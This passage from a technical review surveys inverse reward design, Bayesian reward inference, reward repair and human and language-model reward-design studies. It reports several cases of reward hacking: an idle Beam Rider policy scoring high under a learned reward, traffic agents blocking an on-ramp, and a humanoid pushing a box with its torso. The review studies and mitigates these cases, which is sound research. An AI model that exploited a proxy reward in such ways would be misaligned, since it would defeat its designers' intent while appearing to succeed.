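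All three groups of reward designs went through the same inference, so the expert study tests how to choose environments and does not compare IRD with taking a reward literally. Its participants also knew robotics well. Unlike the Lavaland experiments, though, the study had real people write rewards for a continuous task.

### How 32,000 planning runs took four minutes

To choose a road, the system must compute how the car would behave under each of the 500 weight vectors on each of the 64 candidate roads, which takes 32,000 planning runs per proposal. He and Dragan measured their planner's speed at 2.57 trajectories per second when it handled one road at a time, and at 157.72 when it handled 500 planning problems together.

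| Way of planning | Time for 32,000 runs |
| --- | --- |
| One at a time | 3.5 hours |
| In batches of 500 | 3.4 minutes |
| At an hour per run, as when training a neural network | 3.7 years |

They report that the whole proposal step took four minutes on a rented cloud machine, close to the calculated 3.4. With batching, a designer waits a few minutes for the next road instead of half a day.

Several properties of the task made this possible. The program knows exactly how the car responds to steering and acceleration, so it doesn't have to learn this by trial and error. The dynamics and features are differentiable, so the planner can start with any sequence of controls and improve it by following the gradient of the reward for 200 steps. With a horizon of ten time steps and two controls per step, it only has to adjust 20 numbers. It never lists the states, which would number 100 million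 if each of the four numbers describing the car could take 100 values. Every problem in a batch also has the same form, so the computer can do the same arithmetic on all of them at once. He and Dragan say that such batch planning isn't feasible for general planning problems with non-differentiable dynamics or rewards.

Gradient search can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, such as passing a cone on the wrong side. IRD can tolerate this because its formula uses the behaviour that a proxy actually produces. If the designer judges the car by watching the same planner, the inference doesn't need the best possible trajectory.

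They also took a shortcut in the normalising constant. Sample-Z adds a term for the candidate's own behaviour, which takes one planning run per candidate. He and Dragan keep the extra term but fill it with the behaviour of the designer's own proxy, which they already have:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ̃) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ)

The posterior then treats the designer's proxy as her choice from a menu of that proxy and the sampled ones. Active IRD interprets answers the same way, but here the designer never saw the menu. In the lava example, if the only sampled proxy leads to the dirt path, the shortcut gives each of the three candidates a probability of one third, whereas Sample-Z gives 0.44, 0.44 and 0.13. If the sampled proxy leads to the grass path, the shortcut gives the exact answer. The shortcut therefore works well when the random sample happens to include the good alternatives, which is more likely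 with six weights than with 50.

He and Dragan say their method also suits drones, indoor navigation and robot arms, where engineers know the dynamics. They are less hopeful about reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error. They write that "naively applying RL in the inner loop of reward inference is intractable", and leave open how to combine the two efficiently.

### Comparing recordings instead of planning

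Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, made a similar diagnosis. They list IRD among the methods that solve a planning problem inside the inference loop and say that this limits how far such methods scale. Their solution is to change the evidence. A person ranks recorded trajectories, and the probability of preferring trajectory j to trajectory i under a candidate reward is

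exp(β w·φⱼ) / (exp(β w·φᵢ) + exp(β w·φⱼ))

The denominator has two terms, and the recordings already exist, so scoring a candidate takes no planning and no access to the environment.

The method, Bayesian REX, learned to play five Atari games from screen images. A neural network first learned to summarise each image in 64 features. Its training tasks included predicting the next image, identifying the action taken between two images, and estimating the time between them. Brown and colleagues then froze the network, which made the reward a weighted sum of the 64 features and let them store the feature totals for each recording.

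With 12 recordings, which make 66 pairs to compare, a laptop drew 100,000 samples from the posterior in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have taken more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for each sample, or over a century for all 100,000.

An agent trained on the average of the posterior scored higher than the best recording in all five games. In Breakout, the best recording scored 32 and the agent averaged 391. Training the agent still took a full run of reinforcement learning, but only one for each reward.

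The posterior also exposed reward hacking. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, a policy that never acted survived until the emulator timed out, collecting a small learned reward at every step. Its real score was zero, but its predicted average was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies. At the 5th percentile of the posterior, the idle policy fell to −1,557.1, below the other policy's 31.5. Judging policies by this low percentile applies the same reasoning as risk-averse planning to a task with images instead of grid cells.

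The results for Breakout show that such caution can have a downside. The table compares the best partly trained policy, a policy that never releases the ball, and one trained on the single most probable reward.

| Policy | Real score | Predicted average | Predicted 5th percentile | 5th percentile after two more rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partly trained | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
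| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| Trained on most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |

An agent that chose by the 5th percentile would have picked the policy that scored 41 over the one that scored 401. None of the recordings showed anyone reaching the upper bricks, so, as with the gold, the posterior couldn't rule out that reaching them was bad. Brown and colleagues then added one recording each of the idle policy and the high-scoring one, correctly ranked. After that, choosing by the 5th percentile gave the right policy.

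Rankings avoid the planning runs that Z(w) requires, but they are hard to apply to a written reward. Alice's proxy produces only one trajectory on her training map, so someone has to supply the trajectories she supposedly rejected. Brown and colleagues tried something similar in small gridworlds, giving the method only optimal demonstrations and labelling random behaviour as worse. It did much worse than standard Bayesian inference with more than five demonstrations, but nearly as well with five or fewer. The second result is more encouraging for IRD, where a designer may write only a few proxies. But random behaviour is easy to beat, and Rob learns little about how Alice feels about grass from knowing that she prefers six cells of dirt to 30.

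If the agent instead used the proxy to rank all the recordings, and any of them crossed lava, it would mistake the proxy's arbitrary weight on lava for a real preference.

Brown and colleagues also store the feature totals of finished policies, so that one evaluation gives a policy's value under every sampled reward. This method carries over directly to IRD. An IRD agent with 20 existing policies could find the one with the best worst-case value using 20 evaluations, however many posterior samples it had. This saves computation when the agent acts, but the agent can only choose among those policies. To compute Z(w), it would need the feature totals for a good policy under each possible proxy. Learned successor features could supply those totals without N separate planning runs.

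A network trained on images without lava may learn features that don't distinguish lava from dirt, because nothing in its training required them to. In that case, no posterior over the features' weights can recover the difference, just as with the robot that can't sense wet cement.

### Preferences in the state of a room

Another line of work moved from gridworlds to neural networks, as IRD would have to. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a robot arrives in a room where Alice has lived for some time and finds an unbroken vase in the way, it can infer that she took care not to break it. Their algorithm considers everything Alice might have done before the robot arrived and looks for a reward that makes the present state likely. The robot then combines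 this reward with the one she wrote.

In their gridworlds, the robot avoided a vase that the written reward didn't mention, and it harvested apples although the written reward was zero everywhere. But it broke a vase that stood far from any path Alice would have taken, because the vase's survival there was no evidence of what she wanted. Similarly, IRD learns nothing about lava when the training environments contain none.

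Shah and colleagues summed over all possible pasts with dynamic programming, which requires known dynamics and a small set of states. They also tried sampling from the full posterior, but found it noisy and slow, so they settled for a single best estimate.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the sum with simulation. They trained one network to guess the previous action from the present state and another to guess the previous state, so that the program could run backwards in time. It then runs forwards from where it arrived, using a policy for the current reward estimate. The update to the weights is

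average feature counts going backwards − average feature counts going forwards

When the two match, the reward explains the present state. After each update, the program trains the existing policy a little further instead of planning from scratch.

The experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator with continuous movement. From ten snapshots of a two-legged "cheetah" running forwards, the method learned behaviour that scored 6,917 points, compared with 13,236 for an agent trained on the true reward. For running backwards, the scores were 7,917 and 13,361. Rewarding states that resembled the average snapshot scored 12,829 on running backwards, so simulating the past did not help there. It did help with balancing on one leg, which the full method learned fairly well from a single snapshot and the simpler versions did not learn at all.

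Lindner and colleagues write that the backward networks were hard to train well enough. They kept the simulated past to ten steps or fewer because errors built up over longer stretches. In the 2019 gridworlds, they reproduced the desired behaviour wherever the exact algorithm had, but only with hand-made features. A door that matters in a gridworld is just a location, so nothing about it would lead a network to single it out.

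Their method removes the listing of states and much of the repeated planning. IRD could use the same idea, and without its hardest part. Under MaxEnt-Z, which sums over trajectories instead of proxies, the direction that improves a candidate w is

β × (φ̃ − average feature counts when the agent acts on w)

The first term comes from running Alice's proxy in the training environment, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct the past or train a backward network. It only has to keep one policy up to date as w changes.

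But this gives a single estimate of the reward, and IRD depends on knowing which parts of the reward are uncertain. If the training map has no lava, neither term contains any, so the update never changes lava's weight. If that weight starts at zero, it stays at zero, and Rob drives across the lava. Getting a posterior would take many such searches or a sampler, and a sampler would bring back much of the original computation.

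### Updating the policy alongside the reward

Recent inverse reinforcement learning has made this kind of search more reliable. Older methods trained a policy to completion each time they adjusted the reward. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) alternate one round of policy improvement with a small, bounded adjustment to the reward. They prove that, if the policy computation is exact, every step makes the expert's behaviour more likely under the estimated reward. Their practical algorithm approximates this guarantee. It matched or exceeded earlier methods on MuJoCo and simulated robotics tasks, and they also used it to model real animal behaviour.

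This saves one full planning run per reward update. A written proxy could replace the expert, since the agent can run it any number of times in the training environment. Chen and colleagues say they learn the reward directly, rather than deriving it from learned long-term values, because those values mix the reward with the way the environment works. A reward derived from them can therefore be inaccurate when the environment changes, which is the situation IRD is designed to handle. But their method, too, returns a single reward with no measure of uncertainty, so a risk-averse planner would have no alternative rewards to compare.

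*IR³* (2026) removes a normalising constant algebraically. It compares language models before and after training on human preferences, and infers the reward that would explain the change. In its model, the probability that the trained system gives a response is the original probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward and divided by a constant, which is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. The method takes one response from each version and estimates which came from the trained one. The probabilities of the two possible answers contain the same constant and the same original probabilities, so these cancel and leave only the two rewards.

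The same trick works for IRD if we mix Alice's proxy with some random ones and ask which she wrote. For any candidate w, the constant Z(w) cancels, and the probability of the right answer is exp(β w·φ̃) divided by the sum of such terms over the whole mixture. This is He and Dragan's shortcut, derived another way. The agent still needs a separate planning run to get the feature counts for each random proxy, whereas a language model can produce a contrasting response in seconds. *IR³* also learns a single reward network and acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same policy.

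### Deep reinforcement learning with a written reward

Three searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no application of IRD itself with deep reinforcement learning, but they were not exhaustive, so one may exist. The most similar paper they found, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keeps the written proxy and the worst-case reasoning but drops the posterior.

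It assumes that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations that some existing reference policy visits. Instead of sampling the rewards that meet this condition, the method uses a formula for the worst one. After rescaling the proxy to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the agent maximises

r·R̄ − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − R̄²)

where R̄ is the agent's average proxy reward and χ² measures how much the situations it visits differ from those the reference policy visits. If r is 1, the second part disappears and the agent simply maximises the proxy. As r falls, the agent has more reason to stay close to the reference policy.

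A single training process therefore replaces the candidates, the proxies and Z(w). The experiments used simulators of highway traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, a gridworld, and language-model training in which a small model supplied the proxy reward and a much larger one supplied the true reward. Compared with the earlier method it builds on, the new method did better under worst-case rewards and about as well under the true ones.

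In Rob's case, a reference policy that never touches lava puts no limit on how bad lava could be, so he would avoid it, and he would avoid gold too. The agent detects unfamiliar situations with a second network that compares its behaviour with the reference policy's. When that network had too little training, agents still entered situations the reference policy never visits. In the pandemic and insulin simulators, the network flagged no such situations, possibly because it missed rare ones.

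This approach gives up the probabilities that let an IRD agent choose a useful question. It also needs a reference policy and a value for r, which nobody can measure without the true reward. The experimenters tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. The language-model test also included an ensemble, which might be a simpler way to estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing them. The ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy and did worse than the new method in the worst case.

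*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and gives another reason IRD would have trouble there. According to the paper, IRD assumes that the written reward already produces near-optimal behaviour, which isn't true of the proxies in these tests. The traffic proxy rewards average speed, so the self-driving cars block the on-ramp to keep other vehicles from merging and slowing the highway down. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, so the agent keeps strict rules in place when few people are ill.

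They tested their repair method with comparisons that a program generated from the true reward. After two rounds of corrections, it did better than every tested alternative in three of the four environments and matched the best of them in the fourth, traffic.

An IRD agent that assumed a high β would take the blocked on-ramp as evidence that the designer wanted it blocked. With a low β, it would learn very little from her reward. A faster planner would not help in either case, because her reward fails even on the highway she wrote it for.

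## Studies of people designing rewards

IRD's formula assumes that a designer picks a proxy reward for the behaviour it produces in the training environment, and that her mistakes are random. Researchers can test these assumptions, but the 2017 experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could not, because they used no human designers. Several groups have since watched people write or choose rewards, including crowd workers moving sliders and doctoral students in reinforcement learning.

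### One environment at a time

An engineer usually looks for a single reward that works in all the training environments, and a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one often spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues instead had people write a separate reward for each environment, and used IRD's inference to combine these rewards into one posterior.

Thirty people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, took part in the grid study. Each participant used sliders to set the weights on different terrains for the same five maps, both by writing a separate reward for each map and by writing one joint reward for all five. The agent then planned on 100 new maps, using the average of the posterior for the separate rewards and the written reward itself for the joint one. Separate rewards took less time to write and led to lower regret. Participants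 also found them much easier to write, with an average ease rating of 5.49 against 2.35 for the joint reward.

Ratner and colleagues also ran IRD's inference on the joint reward, so that the agent treated it as evidence about the intended reward instead of optimizing it directly. Regret fell but stayed higher than with separate rewards. They give no separate statistical test for this improvement, but it is evidence that the inference helps with rewards that real people wrote.

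The robot-arm study had 60 participants. They set weights on four features, which measured how close the arm's hand came to a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. They then watched a simulation of the movement a motion planner produced from those weights. Separate rewards again took less time and led to lower regret. The order of the two methods varied between participants, which fixed a weakness of the grid study. Everyone in that study wrote the separate rewards first, so practice could have improved the joint reward or boredom could have made it worse.

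On average across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret. Ratner and colleagues then looked for conditions in which the advantage disappears, with 20 people for each new set of grid maps.

| What they varied | Where separate rewards helped | Where the advantage faded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrains on each map, out of five | Three or four | Two or all five |
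| Number of maps | Five | Three, seven or nine, where the time saved was not significant |
| Number of rewards that produce the desired path on a map | Many | Few |

When every map contains all five terrains, the designer has to balance all five each time, so designing a separate reward for each map doesn't simplify the job. With only two terrains per map, the job is easy either way. Changing the number of maps mainly affected how much time was saved, and separate rewards still led to lower regret. Averaged across all these variations, separate rewards took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret, which were smaller gains than in the main studies.

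The last row of the table is relevant to Carroll's claim about people. Ratner and colleagues measured a map's difficulty by how many reward functions would produce the desired path on it. Participants took longer on maps where few rewards worked, but those maps also led to lower regret later, because a reward that works on a hard map has to be close to the true one. A hard map is therefore useful if the designer succeeds on it. IRD's formula captures this through Z(w), since choosing one of a few good proxies is stronger evidence than choosing one of many.

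In all of these experiments, Ratner and colleagues gave participants the desired trajectory to copy, so that everyone had the same goal and the researchers could calculate regret. The studies therefore measure how well people tune a reward, but not whether they know what they want.

### What experts do when nobody shows them the answer

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 92% of them had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 experts design rewards. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and those who produced the ten best agents received a bonus.

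The task was a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry whenever it didn't eat on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and must then walk to the water. Its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The experts had to choose only four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

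| Agent's state | Task's own score | Reward from expert P23 | Reward from expert P25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fed, but thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both experts gave the highest reward to the right state, but both rewards can fail. Under P23's reward, an agent that stays at the water and drinks earns nearly 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. By a rough calculation, walking back and forth between food and water earns about 0.6 per step if they are three steps apart, so the agent eats. If they are nine steps apart, the agent spends most of its time walking and earns only about 0.4, so it does better by staying at the water and never eating. P25's reward also makes the agent drink indefinitely.

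Booth and colleagues called a reward valid for a given placement of food and water if the best policy under it earned as high a task score as any policy could. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 experts had written a valid reward. When they were as far apart as possible, only 14 had, even though the experts had just four numbers to set in a gridworld.

Booth and colleagues see this pattern as support for IRD, because the rewards were right in some environments and wrong in others. Whether IRD could use these rewards depends on which placements count as training environments. The experts were asked to cover every placement, and the program drew a new one each time they trained an agent. If an IRD agent counts all 12 placements as training, it will take P23's reward as evidence that P23 wanted it to stand at the water when the food was far away. If it counts only the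 placements P23 watched, and those were easy, it can treat the difficult ones as new environments and stay uncertain about them. An expert who trained four agents had about a one in five chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners. Anyone using IRD should therefore record the environments the designer saw, which may be fewer than those she was asked to cover.

### Judging single steps instead of totals

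The experts talked while they worked, and Booth and colleagues analysed the transcripts. They found that 83% of the experts chose rewards by judging how good each state was. One expert, P25, gave the best state 1 and the worst −1 and placed the others in between. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues identify this failure to consider totals as the main cause of the invalid rewards. Earlier research had found the same habit in non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback.

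This is a systematic error, so writing more rewards won't average it out. It also conflicts with IRD's assumption that the designer compares proxies by the behaviour they cause, because these experts often started by rating states. If an agent interpreted the four numbers as ratings, it would correctly learn from P25's reward that being fed and not thirsty is best. But it would also learn that being hungry is better than being thirsty, although the task's score counts only hunger. Booth and colleagues suggest studying such errors and building them into an inference method based on IRD.

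Trial and error looks different in the survey and the observation study. In the observation study, half of the experts named a specific mistake at least once before changing their reward, so they based at least some of their changes on a diagnosis. Others admitted choosing arbitrary values. An IRD agent could learn more from a designer's sequence of corrections than from her final reward, because each correction shows which behaviour she rejected.

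An hour is short, and someone working on a real product would test more environments, but real rewards also have more than four numbers. The experts had more trouble on a larger map. On a 6-by-6 grid, 4 of 12 wrote a reward that was valid in the hardest placement, compared with 10 of 18 on a 4-by-4 grid. Booth and colleagues switched to the smaller grid after the first group struggled. The groups are too small to establish how fast the difficulty grows.

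### Rewards tuned to one learning algorithm

Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to the designer's learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty with a standard learning algorithm under different settings, including the discount factor, which controls how much the agent values later rewards. With the reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1), in the order of the table above, the agent's total score over training was between 5,000 and 20,000 when the discount factor was 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 when it was 0.8. Across all the rewards, the rankings under these two discount factors had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

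The experts had the same problem. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy placement, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert's discarded reward scored 138,092 with an algorithm called DDQN, while the submitted one scored 1,031. However, the threshold for "clearly better" was only 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode. An expert who had tried four rewards also had several chances to cross it by luck.

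If an IRD agent computes the proxy's feature counts with a perfect planner, but the designer was watching a half-trained neural network, the agent will draw conclusions from behaviour she never saw. It can avoid this by running the same learning algorithm she used, but that takes much more computation. If she tuned her reward with deep reinforcement learning, the runs can be slow even in a gridworld. Booth and colleagues needed between 3 and 11 minutes to train each deep-learning agent on their small grid. At that rate, 1,000 sampled proxies would take between two and eight days on one machine.

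### Rewards in published driving research

Researchers who publish a reward function have had more time to think about it than student volunteers in a one-hour session, who may be careless. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examines ten of them closely. It presents eight sanity checks for reward functions, most of which an engineer can apply without training an agent.

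One check compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the trip with the crash a higher total reward.

Another check is to find the crash rate at which driving scores no better than staying parked. Suppose a completed 10-kilometre trip is worth 1 point, staying parked 0, and a crash halfway −100. Driving and staying parked then score equally if the car crashes once for every 100 completed trips, or about once per 1,005 kilometres. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even rate for the nine published rewards and compared it with American accident statistics. The lowest of the nine rates was 2,000 times their estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine rewards came from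 a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

One defence of these numbers is that researchers keep the crash penalty low while the car is still driving badly because a large penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start low and rise as the car improves, and that the reward defining the task should reflect the right attitude to risk from the beginning.

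They were also confident that 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping, which means adding rewards for things that usually accompany good driving. One reward penalised changing lanes, although a car should sometimes change lanes to get away from an erratic driver. Only two of the eight closely examined papers with shaping acknowledged it.

IRD can still learn something from such designers because it interprets a reward through the behaviour it causes in training. A reward that would rank a crash above a parked car may still make the car drive well in the simulator. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car learned a satisfactory policy. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the results, such as cars driving in circles to collect points, and suspect that trial and error had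 removed them. IRD assumes roughly this kind of designer, who corrects what she can see and leaves the rest of the weights wrong. Rewards under which the car still crashes in training are a problem, because they would mislead a trusting agent just as the blocked on-ramp would.

The same checks could help after the inference. An engineer could score the parked car and the crash under every posterior sample, and distrust the posterior if many samples scored the crash higher. Knox and colleagues recommend testing learned rewards this way because engineers otherwise have no obvious way to judge them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. Some of the checks are hard to carry out, though, and the review considers it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour in a domain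 this complex.

Knox and colleagues also tried to write down what a good reward for driving would measure, and immediately found a problem with one obvious feature, the share of the route completed. By that measure, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway is as good as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but the researchers would much rather use the second. Ratner and colleagues' participants never had to work out what to measure in this way, because someone had already decided what the robot should achieve.

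### Choosing a reward without running it

Even a correct reward is hard to recognise on paper. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to help with this. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by their totals, and the score measures how well the two rankings agree:

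σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs ranked in the same order by the reward and by the person, and Q is the number ranked in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

In their example, a reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing then has an expected reward of 4, which ranks it above staying parked, though a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings match on the other five of the six possible pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

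They tested the score with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Experts in Booth and colleagues' study had written many of these rewards. Without the score, participants picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and 55% of participants did no better than chance. With the score, they were right 93% of the time, or 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. Participants also reported less mental effort with the score. One said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function" and guess the outcome, although that participant and two others chose correctly every time without the score.

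The size of the improvement is partly due to the study's design. The ranking participants received came from the task's own score, so it contained no human mistakes. A real expert's ranking would be less reliable and would take time to produce.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning all eight reward weights for the Lunar Lander game from scratch. Participants watched 15 pairs of recorded landings and saw which one an expert preferred in each pair. They then adjusted the weights while a display showed each recording's total reward under those weights. Six of them also saw the alignment score. The researchers trained agents on the finished rewards and counted how often the agents landed with at least one leg on the pad.

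| Source of the reward | Share of successful landings |
| --- | --- |
| Five practitioners without the alignment score | 0.20 |
| Six practitioners with it | 0.63 |
| Weights fitted by computer to 148 of the expert's preferences | 0.70 |
| The game's own reward | 1.00 |

The average for the five participants without the score has a standard error of 0.20. If one person's reward always worked and the other four never did, the average and standard error would be exactly these. Participants without the score made 50 adjustments on average, so they weren't failing for lack of effort. The computer had an advantage over them because it used all 148 preferences, while they had seen only 15.

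Participants in this study couldn't train an agent before submitting a reward, as IRD's designer normally can, because training takes too long for an interactive session. The result is therefore most informative about the case that worried Carroll, where a person has to write a reward for a complex task without a simulator. Most of the small group of specialists failed to set eight reward weights correctly for a lander. They did much better once they had a measure of how well their reward matched an expert's judgements, which didn't require training an agent on the reward.

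*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) takes this division of labour further. It guides a person through naming the outcomes that matter, then selects reward terms that cover them without overlap. The person then states preferences, which narrow the weights to a region consistent with those answers, much like an IRD posterior for a designer who never errs. The computer does the arithmetic that the experts in Hungry Thirsty got wrong.

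### Why non-experts sometimes appear to do better

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compares goals and rewards as ways for people without AI expertise to direct an agent. A goal states only what should be true at the end, while a reward assigns numbers along the way. Participants strongly preferred goals, but they wrote and interpreted rewards about as well as goals. This result seems to contradict the observations of experts.

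This doesn't show that their rewards were good in absolute terms, since they might have been equally bad at goals. Rani and colleagues also use a lenient definition, under which a reward is correct if the target behaviour is among the best available, even if other behaviours do equally well. A reward of zero everywhere meets this definition because it makes every behaviour optimal. They call such a reward underspecified and treat that as a separate problem. As in Ratner and colleagues' studies, the definition assumes that someone has already chosen a target behaviour.

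The conditions of the studies differ in ways that probably matter more than the participants' expertise.

| Study | Who designed the reward | Numbers to set | What they saw beforehand | Could they run the reward? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratner and colleagues, robot arm | 60 crowd workers | 4 | The desired trajectory | Yes, with a planner |
| Booth and colleagues | 30 experts | 4 | A description of the task | Yes, by training an agent |
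| Muslimani and colleagues, Lunar Lander | 11 practitioners | 8 | An expert's choices between recordings | No |

The arm task and Hungry Thirsty both required four numbers, so the number of weights can't explain why the arm task seems manageable while experts made mistakes on Hungry Thirsty. In the arm study, participants could move a slider, watch the planned movement and compare it with the right answer. In Hungry Thirsty, the experts had to judge a learner that varied randomly, in a world whose layout changed between runs. The comparison is loose, because Ratner and colleagues report how much designing separate rewards reduced regret and time, not how many participants found a reward that worked.

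There is better evidence that more environments mean more work for the designer. Ratner and colleagues varied the number of maps directly, and design time rose with it. They also varied how many of the five terrains appeared on each map, but the total number of terrains stayed at five. None of these studies raised the total number of weights while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how a designer's accuracy would change between four weights and 50.

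### Mistaken beliefs about the environment

A designer may also misjudge behaviour because she misunderstands how the world works. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomised trial with 211 participants, mostly undergraduates. The participants helped to plan a route for a character called Elfie across a grid full of holes. Some read that the ground was stable, and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Everyone had the same objective, to reach a cookie without falling.

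The instructions changed how likely people thought Elfie was to slip, which changed their feedback. The effect appeared whether people chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging it, or interrupted a plan by placing obstacles. A method that assumes everyone correctly judges how slippery the ground is would attribute the difference to what people want. For example, if people take a longer route because they wrongly believe the edge is slippery, the method may infer that they prefer longer routes.

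Shaheen and colleagues studied feedback on routes, not written rewards, but a designer who adjusts a proxy makes the same kind of judgement. Suppose Alice believes that dirt paths turn to mud and trap Rob, her robot. She may write a proxy that sends Rob over the grass, even though she would rather protect the lawn. IRD would infer that she doesn't mind Rob crossing the grass.

The researchers deliberately never let participants see Elfie walk the route, so that experience wouldn't correct the beliefs the researchers had given them. A designer who watches Rob cross the dirt in a simulator will see that Rob doesn't get stuck, if the simulator models mud accurately.

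## Current practice: reward functions written by language models

Many robotics researchers now describe a task in a sentence or two and have a language model write the reward code. This could weaken Carroll's claim that IRD scales only as far as people's ability to write a meaningful reward. Most people can write "walk to the package and push it to the target", even if they could never find the reward weights needed to train a humanoid robot to do it.

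### From a description to a trained agent

Eureka (2023) was the first fully automated system in which a language model wrote reward code, received statistics from agents trained on it, and revised the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), an October study from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, sets out the loop that most later systems share. (The study also shortens its subject to "IRD", but it is unrelated to inverse reward design.)

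The language model starts with the task description and information about the simulator, often its source code. It writes several candidate rewards, usually as short Python functions. Some systems discard candidates that crash or look unpromising. The system then trains an agent on each remaining candidate, measures how well each agent did, and keeps the best candidate or a few of the best. The language model gets feedback on the best candidate, such as how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes the next batch.

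In one round on a button-pressing task, a language model wrote eight reward functions from the same description, and all eight passed the checks. The agent trained on the best one pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the agent trained on the worst never did. The description alone evidently wasn't enough to determine the right reward, and training runs were needed to tell the good candidates from the bad.

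Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) improved on Eureka's feedback in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. Eureka's statistics can't distinguish a robot that pushes a package to its target from one that throws it there. The Reward Design Agent divides the instruction into subtasks. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, uses videos of the trained agent to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and explain the score.

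In the package task, the humanoid leaned its torso against the box instead of using its hands. The vision-language model scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and described the problem. The revised code multiplied the reward for moving the box by a measure of contact with both hands, so pushing with the torso no longer earned any reward. The robot was already moving the box to the target by then, but its alignment score, which measures how closely it followed the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search.

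Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent averaged 0.70 for alignment, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the benchmark's human-written rewards. Its success rate was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's but well above the 0.08 for the human-written rewards. On 12 easier table-top tasks, the human-written rewards scored much higher, at 0.68 for alignment and 0.74 for success, but still below both automated systems. The alignment scores came from GPT-4.1, a vision-language model similar to the one that guided the agent's search.

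### How many training runs a search takes

Two other 2026 systems organise the search differently. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prompts the language model to play three roles, which propose unusual rewards, make cautious repairs and combine good rewards. It keeps the five best rewards found so far. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores reusable pieces of reward code and builds each reward as a weighted sum of them, the linear form that IRD uses.

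Each training run in these systems is a planning run in IRD's terms.

| Search | Training runs | What picks the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues, table-top tasks | 4 × 5 = 20 | A vision-language model's subtask scores |
| Lee and colleagues, humanoid tasks | 8 × 5 = 40 | A vision-language model's subtask scores |
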